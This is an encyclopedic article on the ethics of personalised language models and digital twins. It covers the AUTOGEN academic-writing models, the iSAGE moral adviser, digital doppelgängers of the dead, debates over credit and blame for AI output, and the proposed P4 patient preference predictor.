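# Personalised language models and digital twins in the work of Porsdam Mann, Earp, Savulescu and colleagues

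## What a language model of one person is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A personalised LLM is one adapted to text by or about a single person or a small group. Since 2023, a group of ethicists linked to the University of Oxford and the National University of Singapore has proposed several uses for such models. The two best known are AUTOGEN ("AI Unique Tailored Output GENerator"), which drafts academic prose in a scholar's style, and the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor (P4), which would estimate what a patient who can no longer decide would have wanted.

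### The authors and their papers

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu co-wrote all of the main papers. The group is based at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, the Centre for Biomedical Ethics at the National University of Singapore's medical school, and a centre for bioscience innovation law at the University of Copenhagen. Savulescu directs the Singapore centre.

The P4 paper is a wider collaboration. Many of its twelve authors work elsewhere, including at Monash, Hannover, Utrecht, Bonn, Duke and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. Two of them, Annette Rid and David Wendler, had earlier proposed the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP), an algorithm that predicts a patient's wishes from those of similar people. The P4 would be the PPP's successor.

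The main papers, in order of appearance:

- Porsdam Mann and colleagues (May 2023), *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry*, on who deserves credit or blame for what people produce with an LLM.
- Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (October 2023), *AUTOGEN*, which describes four models that the authors trained on their own publications.
- Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (January 2024), *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposes the P4.
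- Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (November 2024), *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, on whether a model of a person could supply some of what people want from a longer life.
- Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (November 2024), *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, which proposes a personalised moral adviser.
- Earp and colleagues (late 2024), *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content*, a survey experiment in four countries.

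### From a general model to a personal one

An LLM works with tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. In training, software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a real text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Overall, training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the training text, where xₜ is the token in position t. This first, general training produces the base model.

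Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of texts. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu (2023) compare the base model to a jack-of-all-trades and fine-tuning to further training in one of the trades. To personalise a model, a developer gathers what a person has written, splits it into passages and runs them through the base model. Where the person habitually wrote "rubbish" but the base model gave a higher probability to "nonsense", training adjusts the weights slightly to make "rubbish" more probable. Many such small adjustments together change the model's output, without anyone writing rules about the person's vocabulary or opinions.

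An epoch is one full pass through the personal texts, and developers often run several. Too few epochs hardly change the model, while too many tend to make it repeat the texts instead of producing new ones in the same style. Earp and colleagues also see epochs as a simple way to give some material more influence. For example, a developer could run more passes over a patient's medical questionnaires than over their shopping history. They describe fine-tuning as a change to the last few layers of the network, though other methods adjust every layer or add small new components.

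A user can also leave the model's weights unchanged and put a person's texts into the prompt, the input to which the model responds. The texts then affect only that conversation, and the model can draw on their exact wording. In a variant called retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. Iglesias and colleagues count both fine-tuning and retrieval as ways to build a personalised LLM. The group has also tried plain prompting. In *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, their reply to critics of the AUTOGEN paper, they describe giving two commercial chatbots information about their own learning styles and asking for summaries to match. Prompting has become a stronger alternative to fine-tuning since the group began, because current models can take in several books at once,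 while GPT-3, used in the first AUTOGEN experiments, could take in only a few pages.

How far fine-tuning personalises a model depends on how much the person has written. A base model has learned the habits of millions of writers, and a few dozen emails will not displace them. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* acknowledges that where a person has written little, the general training may dominate, and the output will then reflect its broader patterns, including its biases. A scholar with a hundred articles is therefore much easier to model than a person who seldom writes anything longer than a text message, and most patients are closer to the second case. A user cannot tell from a fluent first-person paragraph whether most of its content comes from the individual or almost none of it.

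### The digital psychological twin

Earp and colleagues use the term "digital psychological twin" for a personalised LLM that others can ask what its subject would say, prefer or value. The terminology has not settled. The same group has also written of a "digital ethical twin" and a "digital doppelgänger", and Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp later proposed "AI SIM", for AI Simulation of an Individual Mind. *From AI SIM to AI twinning*, a commentary on that proposal, instead describes a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. The caution behind these revisions is sensible, because "twin" suggests a likeness in every respect. A model might resemble its subject in at least three respects, by capturing how the person writes, what they would choose, or what they value.

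In an invented case, Walter, a retired bus driver, has left two thousand emails, and his daughter fine-tunes a model on them. Its output has his short sentences and his jokes about the council. She asks whether he would accept a feeding tube after a severe stroke, and the model produces a refusal that any of his friends would take for his own. Walter would in fact have accepted, because he hoped to make peace with his brother before he died, but he never mentioned this in an email. If the model had instead predicted acceptance because of some remarks about church, it would have been right about his choice but for the wrong reason. Once the brothers had made peace, Walter would refuse the tube, but the model would still predict that he would accept it.

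*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023), the forerunner of the group's work, provides evidence mostly about how well a model can imitate a person's writing. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 for four epochs on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collected four model answers to each without selecting the best, and asked readers to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

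The imitation was remarkably close for a model of that generation, and it drew on an unusually large body of text. Even so, Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the output as a compromise between the base model and the Dennett corpus, and some answers in Dennett's style stated things he would not endorse. The test measured whether readers could tell the model's answers from Dennett's, not whether the model's answers matched his views. Earp and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they cite the Dennett model and AUTOGEN in support of the P4. They write that both concern styles of writing and argument, not medical preferences.

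### A moral adviser that tracks changing values

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini and colleagues propose a personalised LLM named iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics") that would help people see what they care about and how that is changing. Of the group's proposals, this one depends most directly on capturing a person's values.

Giubilini and colleagues start by criticising earlier designs for artificial moral advisers, which they say either treat a person's values as settled or rely on the person to find them by looking inward. Some of these advisers would judge by a fixed moral code. Others, including one that Giubilini and Savulescu had proposed, would apply whatever values the user entered. A "Socratic" adviser designed by the philosophers Lara and Deckers would question users and test their answers for logic and evidence.

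The authors doubt both assumptions. People rarely come to a decision with a finished ranking of values. Experience changes what they care about, and their choices help to form their values as well as express them, an idea the authors trace to Aristotle and Sartre. People also learn what they value in ways other than introspection. They infer it from their own conduct, much as an observer would, and a close friend may notice a pattern they have missed. If an LLM can draw such inferences from a record of someone's writing and behaviour, then an LLM adapted to that record could provide what the older advisers lack.

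The user would choose what goes into the record, which might include reflections on ethical questions, social media posts, questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas and perhaps behavioural data. The model could run on the user's own computer to protect privacy. When asked for advice, iSAGE would produce a statement of the form "a person who made these past choices puts values x and y above value z, and so would probably do a and not b". It would also give a degree of confidence and list the factors behind the result, and the user could reject the result.

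The paper's example is Alex, who cares about family and loyalty, phones her parents every week and visits them every holiday. She then takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE could alert her that the gaps between visits are growing and suggest a video call before the next trip. Over a year, it could show that her conduct had shifted from family towards career and success, and leave her to decide whether she wanted that.

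A general assistant with access to Alex's calendar could count the visits without a model of her. Fine-tuning alone also gives a poor picture of change, because it blends a decade of messages into one set of weights, which then stay fixed. To follow a shift in values, the system would need dated material, regular updates and a way to compare one period with another. Giubilini and colleagues do envisage continuous data sources and the analysis of patterns over time, and these would do more than fine-tuning to answer their complaint about static advisers.

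The authors say feasibility is uncertain. They cite studies in which LLMs modelled people's attitudes to investment risk, or judged a user's preferences from a short description with over 80% accuracy when the model's reported confidence was high. They say nobody had tested these abilities for self-knowledge or moral guidance, and describe their own contribution as "theoretical only".

A model of someone's past values may also entrench them. Suppose iSAGE describes Alex as a person who now puts career first. She accepts the description and turns down a family holiday, and the refusal enters the record. The next description is more confident and looks more accurate, because her conduct has come to fit it. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might override a person's authority over the self and produce self-fulfilling prophecies. They add that it might discourage people,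 as when an environmentalist learns how far her conduct falls short and gives up the cause.

They do not offer a full reply, but the design provides part of one. iSAGE would give reasons and leave the decision to the user, so even a description the user rejects could prompt useful reflection. *Rage against the authority machines*, a later paper on moral advisers, makes a related case for iSAGE and the Socratic design. It argues that advisers that hand down answers invite deference, which is a poor way to improve one's moral judgement. The design helps users who are inclined to argue more than those who take the description as established fact, and a description drawn from one's own emails may be harder to dismiss than a stranger's advice. The proposal leaves open the empirical question of whether people would argue with such a system or defer to it.

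### Could a twin continue what matters in a life?

The doppelgänger paper, by Iglesias and colleagues, considers models of dead users rather than living ones. It discusses three aims people may have in wanting to live longer: to go on having experiences, to leave a legacy or affect the world, and to sustain relationships with particular people. Iglesias and colleagues assume that present and near-future LLMs have no subjective experience, so a digital doppelgänger cannot serve the first aim, but they argue that it could partly serve the other two.

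Their main example is a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80% of her last book. She fine-tunes a model on all her work, writes a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run the model after her death. It produces the remaining 20% in her voice, and she would have endorsed the result. Although the model has no intentions, hers are largely fulfilled. It seems right to them to say that she "finished" the novel through her doppelgänger, in a second-best way. Their reasoning distinguishes desires to experience something from desires for something to happen. A wish to see a comet return goes unfulfilled if one is in a coma when it comes, but a wish for one's side to win a war can come true after one's death. The wish for a finished novel is of the second kind.

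Iglesias and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is a set of psychological links between a person now and someone later, such as memory, belief, desire and character, rather than strict identity. Parfit called these links Relation-R. Iglesias and colleagues define a weaker "Relation-D", in which the same links hold but one side has no inner experience. To test whether Relation-D matters, they imagine that a missile is about to strike and that a machine can, in the seconds left, build a perfect doppelgänger of you from everything you have written or said. They ask whether you would have any reason, for your own sake, to use the machine. They expect readers to disagree about the answer and are unsure themselves. They tentatively rank concern for a doppelgänger below concern for a future self with the same living brain, and below concern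 for a conscious replica. But all these relations come in degrees, so the novelist might have reason to spend her last lucid months training the model if it would finish the book better than her own declining self could, though they do not claim that the doppelgänger would be her.

Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, mention Sun Kai, who talks every day with an AI avatar of his dead mother. Iglesias and colleagues compare such attachments to that of a spouse who keeps caring for a partner in a coma. They think it would be misguided to call that relationship worthless because only one side experiences it.

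The most direct reply is that the plan can defeat its own purpose. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) raises this objection to both the legacy and the relational aims. For example, if the novelist wanted to leave a book that is truly hers, a final fifth that she did not write may take away the quality she cared about. *Who Achieves What?* (2025) likewise finds that these supposedly objective goods have a subjective side. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers*, grants that the technology may help with certain aims, including the novelist's, but holds that doppelgängers will matter when they are conscious.

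The novelist has a fair defence against the authenticity objection. She chose the method, supplied the training material and fixed the plot in an outline, and a painting is not obviously a fake because an assistant completed it from the master's drawings. The defence weakens as the outline becomes less detailed, and a conversation has no outline. When a widower asks his wife's doppelgänger whether he should sell the house, the reply is an extrapolation that she never saw or approved. The novel example also stipulates that the writer would have endorsed the ending. In a real case, nobody could confirm this after the writer's death, because only she could have done so.

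## AUTOGEN and who deserves credit for its output

AUTOGEN was the group's first personalised LLM. Porsdam Mann and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the papers of Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu separately, and then on the papers of all three together, which gave four models. Porsdam Mann and Savulescu explain that the group used only each researcher's first-author articles, because the researchers had largely written those themselves. Each model received the title and abstract of an existing or hypothetical paper and drafted an introduction to it.

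Many of the drafts were better than those of the base GPT-3 in format, style, overall quality and new ideas. The drafts also varied more in quality and tended to get worse as they went on. The group thought the models more useful for prose than for ideas. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning, the group built new versions. According to *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, these kept to the right format more consistently, were more coherent over long passages and handled other kinds of prompt, but otherwise performed much like the originals.

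The authors judged the output themselves, and informally. They know their own prose better than anyone, but they also had a stake in the result. A fine-tuned model could also beat base GPT-3 simply by learning how a bioethics introduction usually goes, without picking up much that is distinctive of Earp or Savulescu. *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, a later overview, presents it as established that such models outperform those that haven't been fine-tuned, but an informal trial can't support so firm a claim.

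### Newer evidence on imitating a writer

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a much more careful test, though on literary rather than academic prose. They asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes and three LLMs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. In one condition, the LLMs were prompted with instructions and examples. In the other, which covered 30 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Readers compared pairs of human and machine passages, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style.

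When the LLMs had only a prompt, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality. Fine-tuning reversed this. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that trained writers would choose the fine-tuned model's passage 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. For general readers, the estimates were 80% and 70%. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The researchers attribute the reversal to the loss of features typical of AI writing, such as clichés.

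They found almost no relation between how much an author had written and how well the model did. However, every author in the sample had published books, so the finding does not extend to people who have written very little. The human passages were also imitations, so the test does not show that readers would mistake the model for Han Kang herself. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better from a prompt alone. Within these limits, the study supports the stylistic part of the AUTOGEN claim. It did not test whether a model can argue like its subject, which matters more in a philosophy paper.

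Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report a closely related experiment, followed by interviews with 21 of the writers. Many of those who learned that they had preferred machine text lost confidence in their judgement and began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the finished page. Debates about credit for AI-assisted work also depend on how much process and intention matter, because two identical texts can be produced in very different ways.

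### The credit–blame asymmetry

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that using an LLM makes credit harder to earn but leaves the standards for blame where they were. The argument has four premises, of which the paper states the first two outright and mostly takes the others for granted:

1. A person can deserve blame for a bad outcome through recklessness or negligence, without having intended it.
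2. To deserve credit for a good outcome, a person must make some effort, show some talent or sacrifice something.
3. An LLM lets people produce good text with little effort, talent or sacrifice.
4. People who use an LLM still have a duty to take care over what they publish.

Porsdam Mann and Savulescu illustrate the conclusion with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and floods the house. The apprentice is to blame for the flood because he was careless with magic. Even if the spell had worked, he would have deserved less credit for the chores than if he had done them by hand.

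The first two premises produce an asymmetry even without AI. Someone who forwards an investment tip without reading it may deserve blame if it ruins a friend, but hardly any credit if it makes the friend rich. LLMs make such cases far more common. The third premise is the weakest because it is true only of some uses. A scholar may spend a week questioning a model, rejecting drafts and checking references. The asymmetry follows from effortless use of an LLM, so "entails" in the paper's title is too strong. The fourth premise is sound and may understate the duty. LLMs cannot assess the quality of the information they use, so people who vet generated text need to pay extra attention, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out.

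The paper warns of "achievement gaps", in which useful work gets done but no human can claim it as an achievement. It recommends that authors disclose how they used an LLM and attach the prompts and output as an appendix, unless they used it only to suggest a new title or rephrase a few lines. An LLM that contributes substantially should appear in the acknowledgements but not as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Following their own advice, the authors disclosed that they had used ChatGPT to brainstorm.

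The group proposes co-creation as an answer to the loss of credit. The user acts as a senior co-author or editor, checking each result for accuracy and fit and refining it over several rounds instead of pasting it in unread.

### How the public assigns credit and blame

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues examined whether people judge a user's credit or blame for an LLM's output differently when the model has learned from the user's own work. In 2023, they surveyed 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who produces a blog post with a standard LLM, with an LLM fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, or by hand using information from the internet. Robin skims the post and publishes it. The post is full of useful information in half the versions and harmful disinformation in the other half. Participants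 rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

The table gives the differences in average ratings that Earp and colleagues found. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: personalised LLM against standard LLM | +14.3* | +17.6* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
| Credit: standard LLM against no LLM | −18.5* | −24.7* | −11.8* | no data |
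| Credit: personalised LLM against no LLM | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 | no data |
| Blame: personalised LLM against standard LLM | +1.8 | −2.7 | +5.3* | +3.7 |
| Blame: standard LLM against no LLM | +11.4* | +5.5 | −3.1 | no data |
| Blame: personalised LLM against no LLM | +13.2* | +2.7 | +2.2 | no data |

There are no Singapore figures for writing by hand because the researchers discarded that group's data before the analysis. A programming error had shown the participants information about LLMs before they gave their ratings.

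Personalisation clearly raised credit in three of the four countries. Earp and colleagues add that Robin received about as much credit with a personalised LLM as with none. This slightly overstates the similarity, since Robin received slightly less credit with the personalised LLM in all three countries with data, and the difference in China narrowly missed significance. The blame results mostly fitted the theory, since using an LLM never significantly reduced blame. However, British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of LLM, which the researchers had not predicted. Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using the personalised one, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience of LLMs and attitudes to technology.

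Blame ratings were higher than credit ratings throughout, even when Robin wrote the post by hand, so that gap cannot be an effect of AI. The two scales may also not be comparable. The finding that a standard LLM lowered credit without lowering blame is better evidence for the asymmetry.

Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, extended the work to pictures. In two studies, they showed 774 British participants identical paintings described as made by hand, with a standard image generator, or with a generator personalised to the artist. Participants thought the artist deserved more credit and had a stronger claim to authorship with the personalised generator than with the standard one, but they did not find the picture more beautiful and were no more willing to call it "true art".

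These studies measure what people believe about credit, and people can be wrong about who deserves it. Some participants in the four-country study seem to have misunderstood the technology. One thought the personalised post was "mainly composed of the author's own data", when a fine-tuned model still gets most of its knowledge from general training. Robin only skims the post, which falls well short of the group's own standard of co-creation, yet participants gave Robin nearly full credit for the personalised version. Either the public is too generous or the standard is too strict, and a survey cannot settle which. Earp and colleagues suggest that authorship and intellectual property may be easier to claim for the output of a personalised model. The ratings may help predict which rules people would accept, but justifying such rights requires an argument about what the user contributed.

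### Is the model a tool or a cloned colleague?

In a commentary on AUTOGEN, the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who co-wrote the credit–blame paper, raised the most searching objection. According to *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, he sets aside factual errors and imagines a fully competent model, which he suggests would be more like a co-author, or an academic clone, than a tool that enhances the researcher.

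Nyholm notes that other philosophers wrote in Saul Kripke's style during his lifetime, and nobody thought that this enhanced Kripke's own work. He also imagines a scholar with advanced impairments who secretly relies on an AUTOGEN for all new work. He asks whether the model's papers would still enhance the scholar's work if other people kept using it after the scholar's death. If they would not, it is hard to see why the earlier papers did. In another comparison, a researcher asks experts on the researcher's past work to write new material, then edits it slightly and signs it. Nyholm thinks the experts deserve most of the credit.

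John McMillan, another co-author of the credit–blame paper, reaches a different conclusion about a similar case. The writer Jorge Luis Borges distinguished Borges the living man from Borges the author, who has outlived him. McMillan suggests that if the living Borges had trained an LLM and been happy for it to continue writing on his behalf, the causal connection might be strong enough to make the later works his.

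Consent explains much of the difference between the two philosophers' cases, since this Borges chose his successor and Kripke did not commission his imitators. But consent mainly affects whose name may go on the cover. A dead author puts no new effort into a story and cannot correct it, so the story could count as one of his works without adding to his achievements.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to Nyholm that heads of biomedical laboratories often sign papers drafted by junior colleagues, and that Renaissance masters put their names to their assistants' work. They add that an AUTOGEN, unlike an assistant, is not conscious and cannot be treated unfairly if it gets no credit. They think it would be a problem for them to claim credit for a paper written by a model of Nyholm, but less of a problem if Nyholm did so. For scholars without impairments, they would award credit in proportion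 to the quality and degree of co-creation.

The laboratory example supports Nyholm's view, because it results in a co-authored paper. The fairness argument shows that leaving the model unacknowledged wrongs nobody, but not that the user has earned the model's share of the credit. Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves accept that a work with too little human input has no author.

Nyholm asked about a researcher who adds very little to the draft. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply by appealing to co-creation, in which the researcher adds a great deal. A scholar who checks every claim, cuts the weak arguments and rewrites half the text clearly deserves some credit, but would deserve just as much if the draft had come from ordinary ChatGPT, so this part of the reply doesn't depend on personalisation. For a researcher who only edits lightly, the co-creation standard leads to much the same verdict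 as Nyholm's.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues could justify the scholar's credit by her earlier papers, which took real effort and without which the model would not exist. Suppose that two historians, Ruth and Omar, agree to exchange models, and each uses the other's to draft a paper. They check and rewrite equally carefully. If Ruth's draft extends an argument that Omar developed, she owes him credit for it. If she had used her own model, the argument would have been hers, but she already earned credit for it when she first published it. Her new achievement is what she adds now, which is the same with either model. Her earlier papers give her a reasonable claim to control her own model, and perhaps to sign its output, but they do not make up for a lack of work on the new paper.

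Porsdam Mann and colleagues make an exception for impaired scholars. They think fairness and inclusion favour letting these scholars claim credit even if the model does most of the work. This is persuasive for a scholar who can no longer type but can still judge a draft, but much less so for one who can no longer follow the argument, because nobody could then vouch for the paper. They offer the exception as a matter of policy, and it is hard to derive from their premise that credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice.

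### Can unvetted text mean anything?

Ostertag (2023), in *Meaning by Courtesy*, criticises the output itself. Readers normally assume that somebody wrote a text in good faith and meant it to be true and coherent. On Ostertag's view, this assumption fails for an LLM because it has no intention to communicate anything, and readers themselves supply any coherence or novelty they find in its text. Readers who trust the text as usual will miss falsehoods and contradictions. Ostertag accepts that an automatic email receipt has meaning, because a person set it up to convey that message, but sees nothing comparable in an LLM.

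*AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* gives three answers. First, words can have a literal meaning, or get one from their context or function, regardless of what their author intended. Lawyers, for example, interpret treaties partly by the ordinary sense of the terms and by later practice. Second, LLMs learn from an enormous number of sentences that people did mean. Third, an editor who vets and affirms a generated text gives it their own communicative intention, even if they don't change a word.

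The third answer is the best of these. A minister who reads out an aide's speech can mean every word of it. But the answer covers only text that the editor has understood and checked, and readers usually cannot tell whether that happened, so Ostertag's warning about trust still applies. Affirming a text also earns little credit for it because, by the group's own premises, signing an unchanged draft makes someone answerable for its errors but does little to make its merits their achievement.

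### Recycled ideas and more papers

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini worry that AUTOGEN will make it easier to repackage old ideas and to write up poor ones. A model of a scholar would also reproduce the biases in that scholar's papers. In ethics these may be hard to spot, because they can lie in the choice of framework or in cultural assumptions. Sebastian Laacke and Charlotte Gauckler say the model would also reproduce prejudices, blind spots and fallacies. They doubt that LLMs can summarise an argument properly, let alone do the reflective work that ethics requires. Porsdam Mann and colleagues had Claude 2 summarise Laacke and Gauckler's commentary, printed the summary in their reply, and judged it fair if imperfect.

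On bias, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that people also reproduce their own weaknesses when they write without an LLM, and that LLMs can help find these weaknesses. They expect careful editing to deal with factual errors. Resnik and Hosseini say their concerns are mostly about widespread and indiscriminate use, and accept that some uses, such as drafting lecture notes, may be harmless.

Editing is a good way to catch invented references, but it is poor at catching blind spots, because the person checking the draft wrote the papers that trained the model and is likely to find its assumptions natural. A colleague or a differently trained model would make a better critic, but co-creation, as the authors describe it, does not require either.

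Erler (2023), in *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish?*, is more concerned with the effects on academic life. Scholars under pressure to publish may produce ever more barely publishable papers, and journals may struggle to find reviewers for them. Reviewers might then use AI to avoid reading the papers in full. Erler also expects thinking to become more uniform, because a few companies supply the models, whose biases may overlap, and many researchers may receive the same suggestions in response to similar prompts. As pressure grows, researchers will have less time to develop their own ideas and will turn to the models more often. Personalisation may preserve differences in style, but Erler doubts that it would preserve differences in thought, because reproducing a person's reasoning is much harder than reproducing their prose.

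Erler opposes a ban, partly because detectors are unreliable. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector caught only 3% of passages from fine-tuned models, which strengthens that argument but also means that any disclosure rule would depend largely on honesty. Erler would instead have journals and hiring committees insist on quality over quantity. Porsdam Mann and colleagues agree, and concede that higher productivity will probably raise expectations. They add that scholars could use the time saved to work a four-day week. Few scholars competing for a permanent post could do so without falling behind rivals who spend the fifth day on another paper. Erler's remedy is better, but it relies on reviewers who would have more submissions to read.

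### Junior and disabled scholars

Personalised models might widen the gap between established scholars and newcomers, since those who have published most have the most training material. In a commentary, Hazem Zohny argues that the models could instead narrow it, because junior researchers could fine-tune a model on senior colleagues' work, and copyright does not protect a writing style. Zohny also thinks some loss of variety would be welcome if academic prose became clearer, and proposes using LLMs to adapt papers to each reader's needs.

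Varma, writing partly from personal experience, argues that LLMs could help people with impairments enter academia as well as stay in it. The benefits would be uneven. Some impairments make the tools hard to use, and using them well requires writing skills that heavy reliance on a model may erode.

*AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* combines the two suggestions. A disabled scholar with few publications could, with permission, start from a model of a supervisor's work and add their own papers to the training data over time. The proposal is sensible, but it fits poorly with the idea that a scholar's claim to the output rests on having written the training material. The newcomer would have written almost none of it, so any credit would have to come from their work on the new paper.

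## Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Earp and colleagues open the P4 paper with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who has a cardiac arrest at home. An ambulance crew resuscitates her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but with no sign of awareness, and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. The doctors ask her family whether to continue this treatment or stop it and let her die. S had made no advance directive, a document that records a person's treatment wishes in case they lose the capacity to decide, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. The case closely resembles that of Terri Schiavo, which led to a long court battle in Florida.

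### Substituted judgment and the PPP

When a patient cannot decide, a surrogate, often a relative, decides for her. In many countries the surrogate should follow the standard of substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have if able. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) split this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should make that choice for her. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses what would benefit the patient most.

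Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe a widely accepted order of priority for surrogates. They should first follow any wishes the patient expressed. If there are none, they should follow the wishes they can infer from her values and past choices, and if they can't infer any, they should act in her best interests. S left no instructions, so her family has to infer what she would have wanted.

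Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would have wanted, and many find the responsibility distressing. Rid and Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor (PPP) in 2014 to help with both. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and would record each person's age, sex, religion, education and similar details. An algorithm would use the correlations to estimate the probability that a patient with given characteristics would refuse a treatment in a given situation. If 70 of every 100 women resembling a patient would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the PPP would put the probability that she would refuse at about 70%. Doctors and surrogates could use the figure as an aid to discussion, as a default that the surrogate may reject, or as a stronger default that they follow unless they have a compelling reason not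 to.

We can't tell from the figure whether S belongs with the 70 or the 30. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), compares this with a problem in law. If one company runs 70% of the buses in a town, most courts would hesitate to hold it liable for a bus accident on that fact alone, even though one of its buses was probably involved. Sharadin concludes only that anyone who thinks such evidence is a serious problem in court should also worry about using it to predict what a patient would want.

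John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, is also uneasy about using a PPP in life-or-death cases. On a strong version of this view, surrogates should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have taken into account. Suppose S would have refused tube feeding because she had watched her grandfather spend years in a coma. The PPP would correctly recommend against tube feeding, but it would do so because women of her age usually refuse it, without taking her experience with her grandfather into account.

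The comparison with a court is limited, because a court can dismiss a claim for lack of evidence, but S's doctors have no neutral option. Continuing to feed her is also a decision. If the family has no better evidence, group statistics are preferable to a guess. Still, the objection is a good reason to look for evidence about S herself, which the P4 is meant to supply.

### How the P4 would work

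The P4 would be an LLM fine-tuned on material by or about the patient. Earp and colleagues describe five versions, which developers could combine. The last column of the table shows how each would apply to S.

| Version | Material | In S's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient's own writing, such as emails and posts, perhaps with health records and transcribed talks with doctors | Possible if she wrote enough |
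| 2 | Her answers, while competent, to questions about hypothetical treatments | Only if someone asked her before she collapsed |
| 3 | Her choices in experiments that make people trade one value against another, perhaps in a phone game | Only if she had taken part |
| 4 | Answers from relatives and friends about her preferences | Possible, but her family disagrees |
| 5 | Any of the above, added to a base model trained on population data | Possible if such a base model exists |

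A healthy 26-year-old is unlikely to have answered questions about feeding tubes, so S's model would probably lack the most relevant material. If developers used her relatives' answers instead, they would build the family's disagreement into the model. The result could then depend largely on how they weighted her husband's answers against her parents'. A population base model would bring back group statistics, though only as a starting point.

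The P4 would predict which treatment S would prefer, and also her process preferences, such as how far she would want her family involved. It would also estimate how certain she was and how strong each preference was. S might, for instance, have cared more about sparing her parents the decision than about which treatment they chose. Her certainty is easy to confuse with the model's confidence in its prediction. The model could predict with high confidence that S was undecided, and her family would need to know both her certainty and the model's confidence.

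Giving medical records extra training passes requires a judgement about how much they should count. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that the designers of a predictor must choose which inputs to include and how to weigh them, and that more than one choice may be reasonable. A model trained with five passes over S's records and one over her messages might predict refusal, while a model trained with equal passes over both might predict acceptance. Earp and colleagues would test how different weightings affect accuracy. These tests could find the weighting that is most accurate across many people, but it might still be wrong for S.

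### The argument for the P4

Six premises make up the case for the P4:

1. When a patient can no longer decide, others should follow the preferences and values she held when last autonomous.
2. Surrogates often do not know what these were.
3. A P4 could infer them more accurately than surrogates or a PPP.
4. Because a P4 would draw on the patient's own material, its predictions would reflect her own reasons and values.
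5. Following such a prediction is a way of respecting the autonomy she once had.
6. Safeguards can deal with concerns about consent, privacy and process.

Earp and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop the P4 and, if it works, offer it as an aid to surrogates. There is good evidence that surrogates often predict patients' wishes poorly, but only experiments can show whether a P4 would do better. The duty to follow the patient's former wishes is more controversial, because some people would also consider the family's well-being, even when it conflicts with those wishes. Earp and colleagues take no side on this, but note that such conflicts may be uncommon because most patients care about their families. Most of the philosophical criticism concerns the argument's other premises.

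### Whose reasons would the model use?

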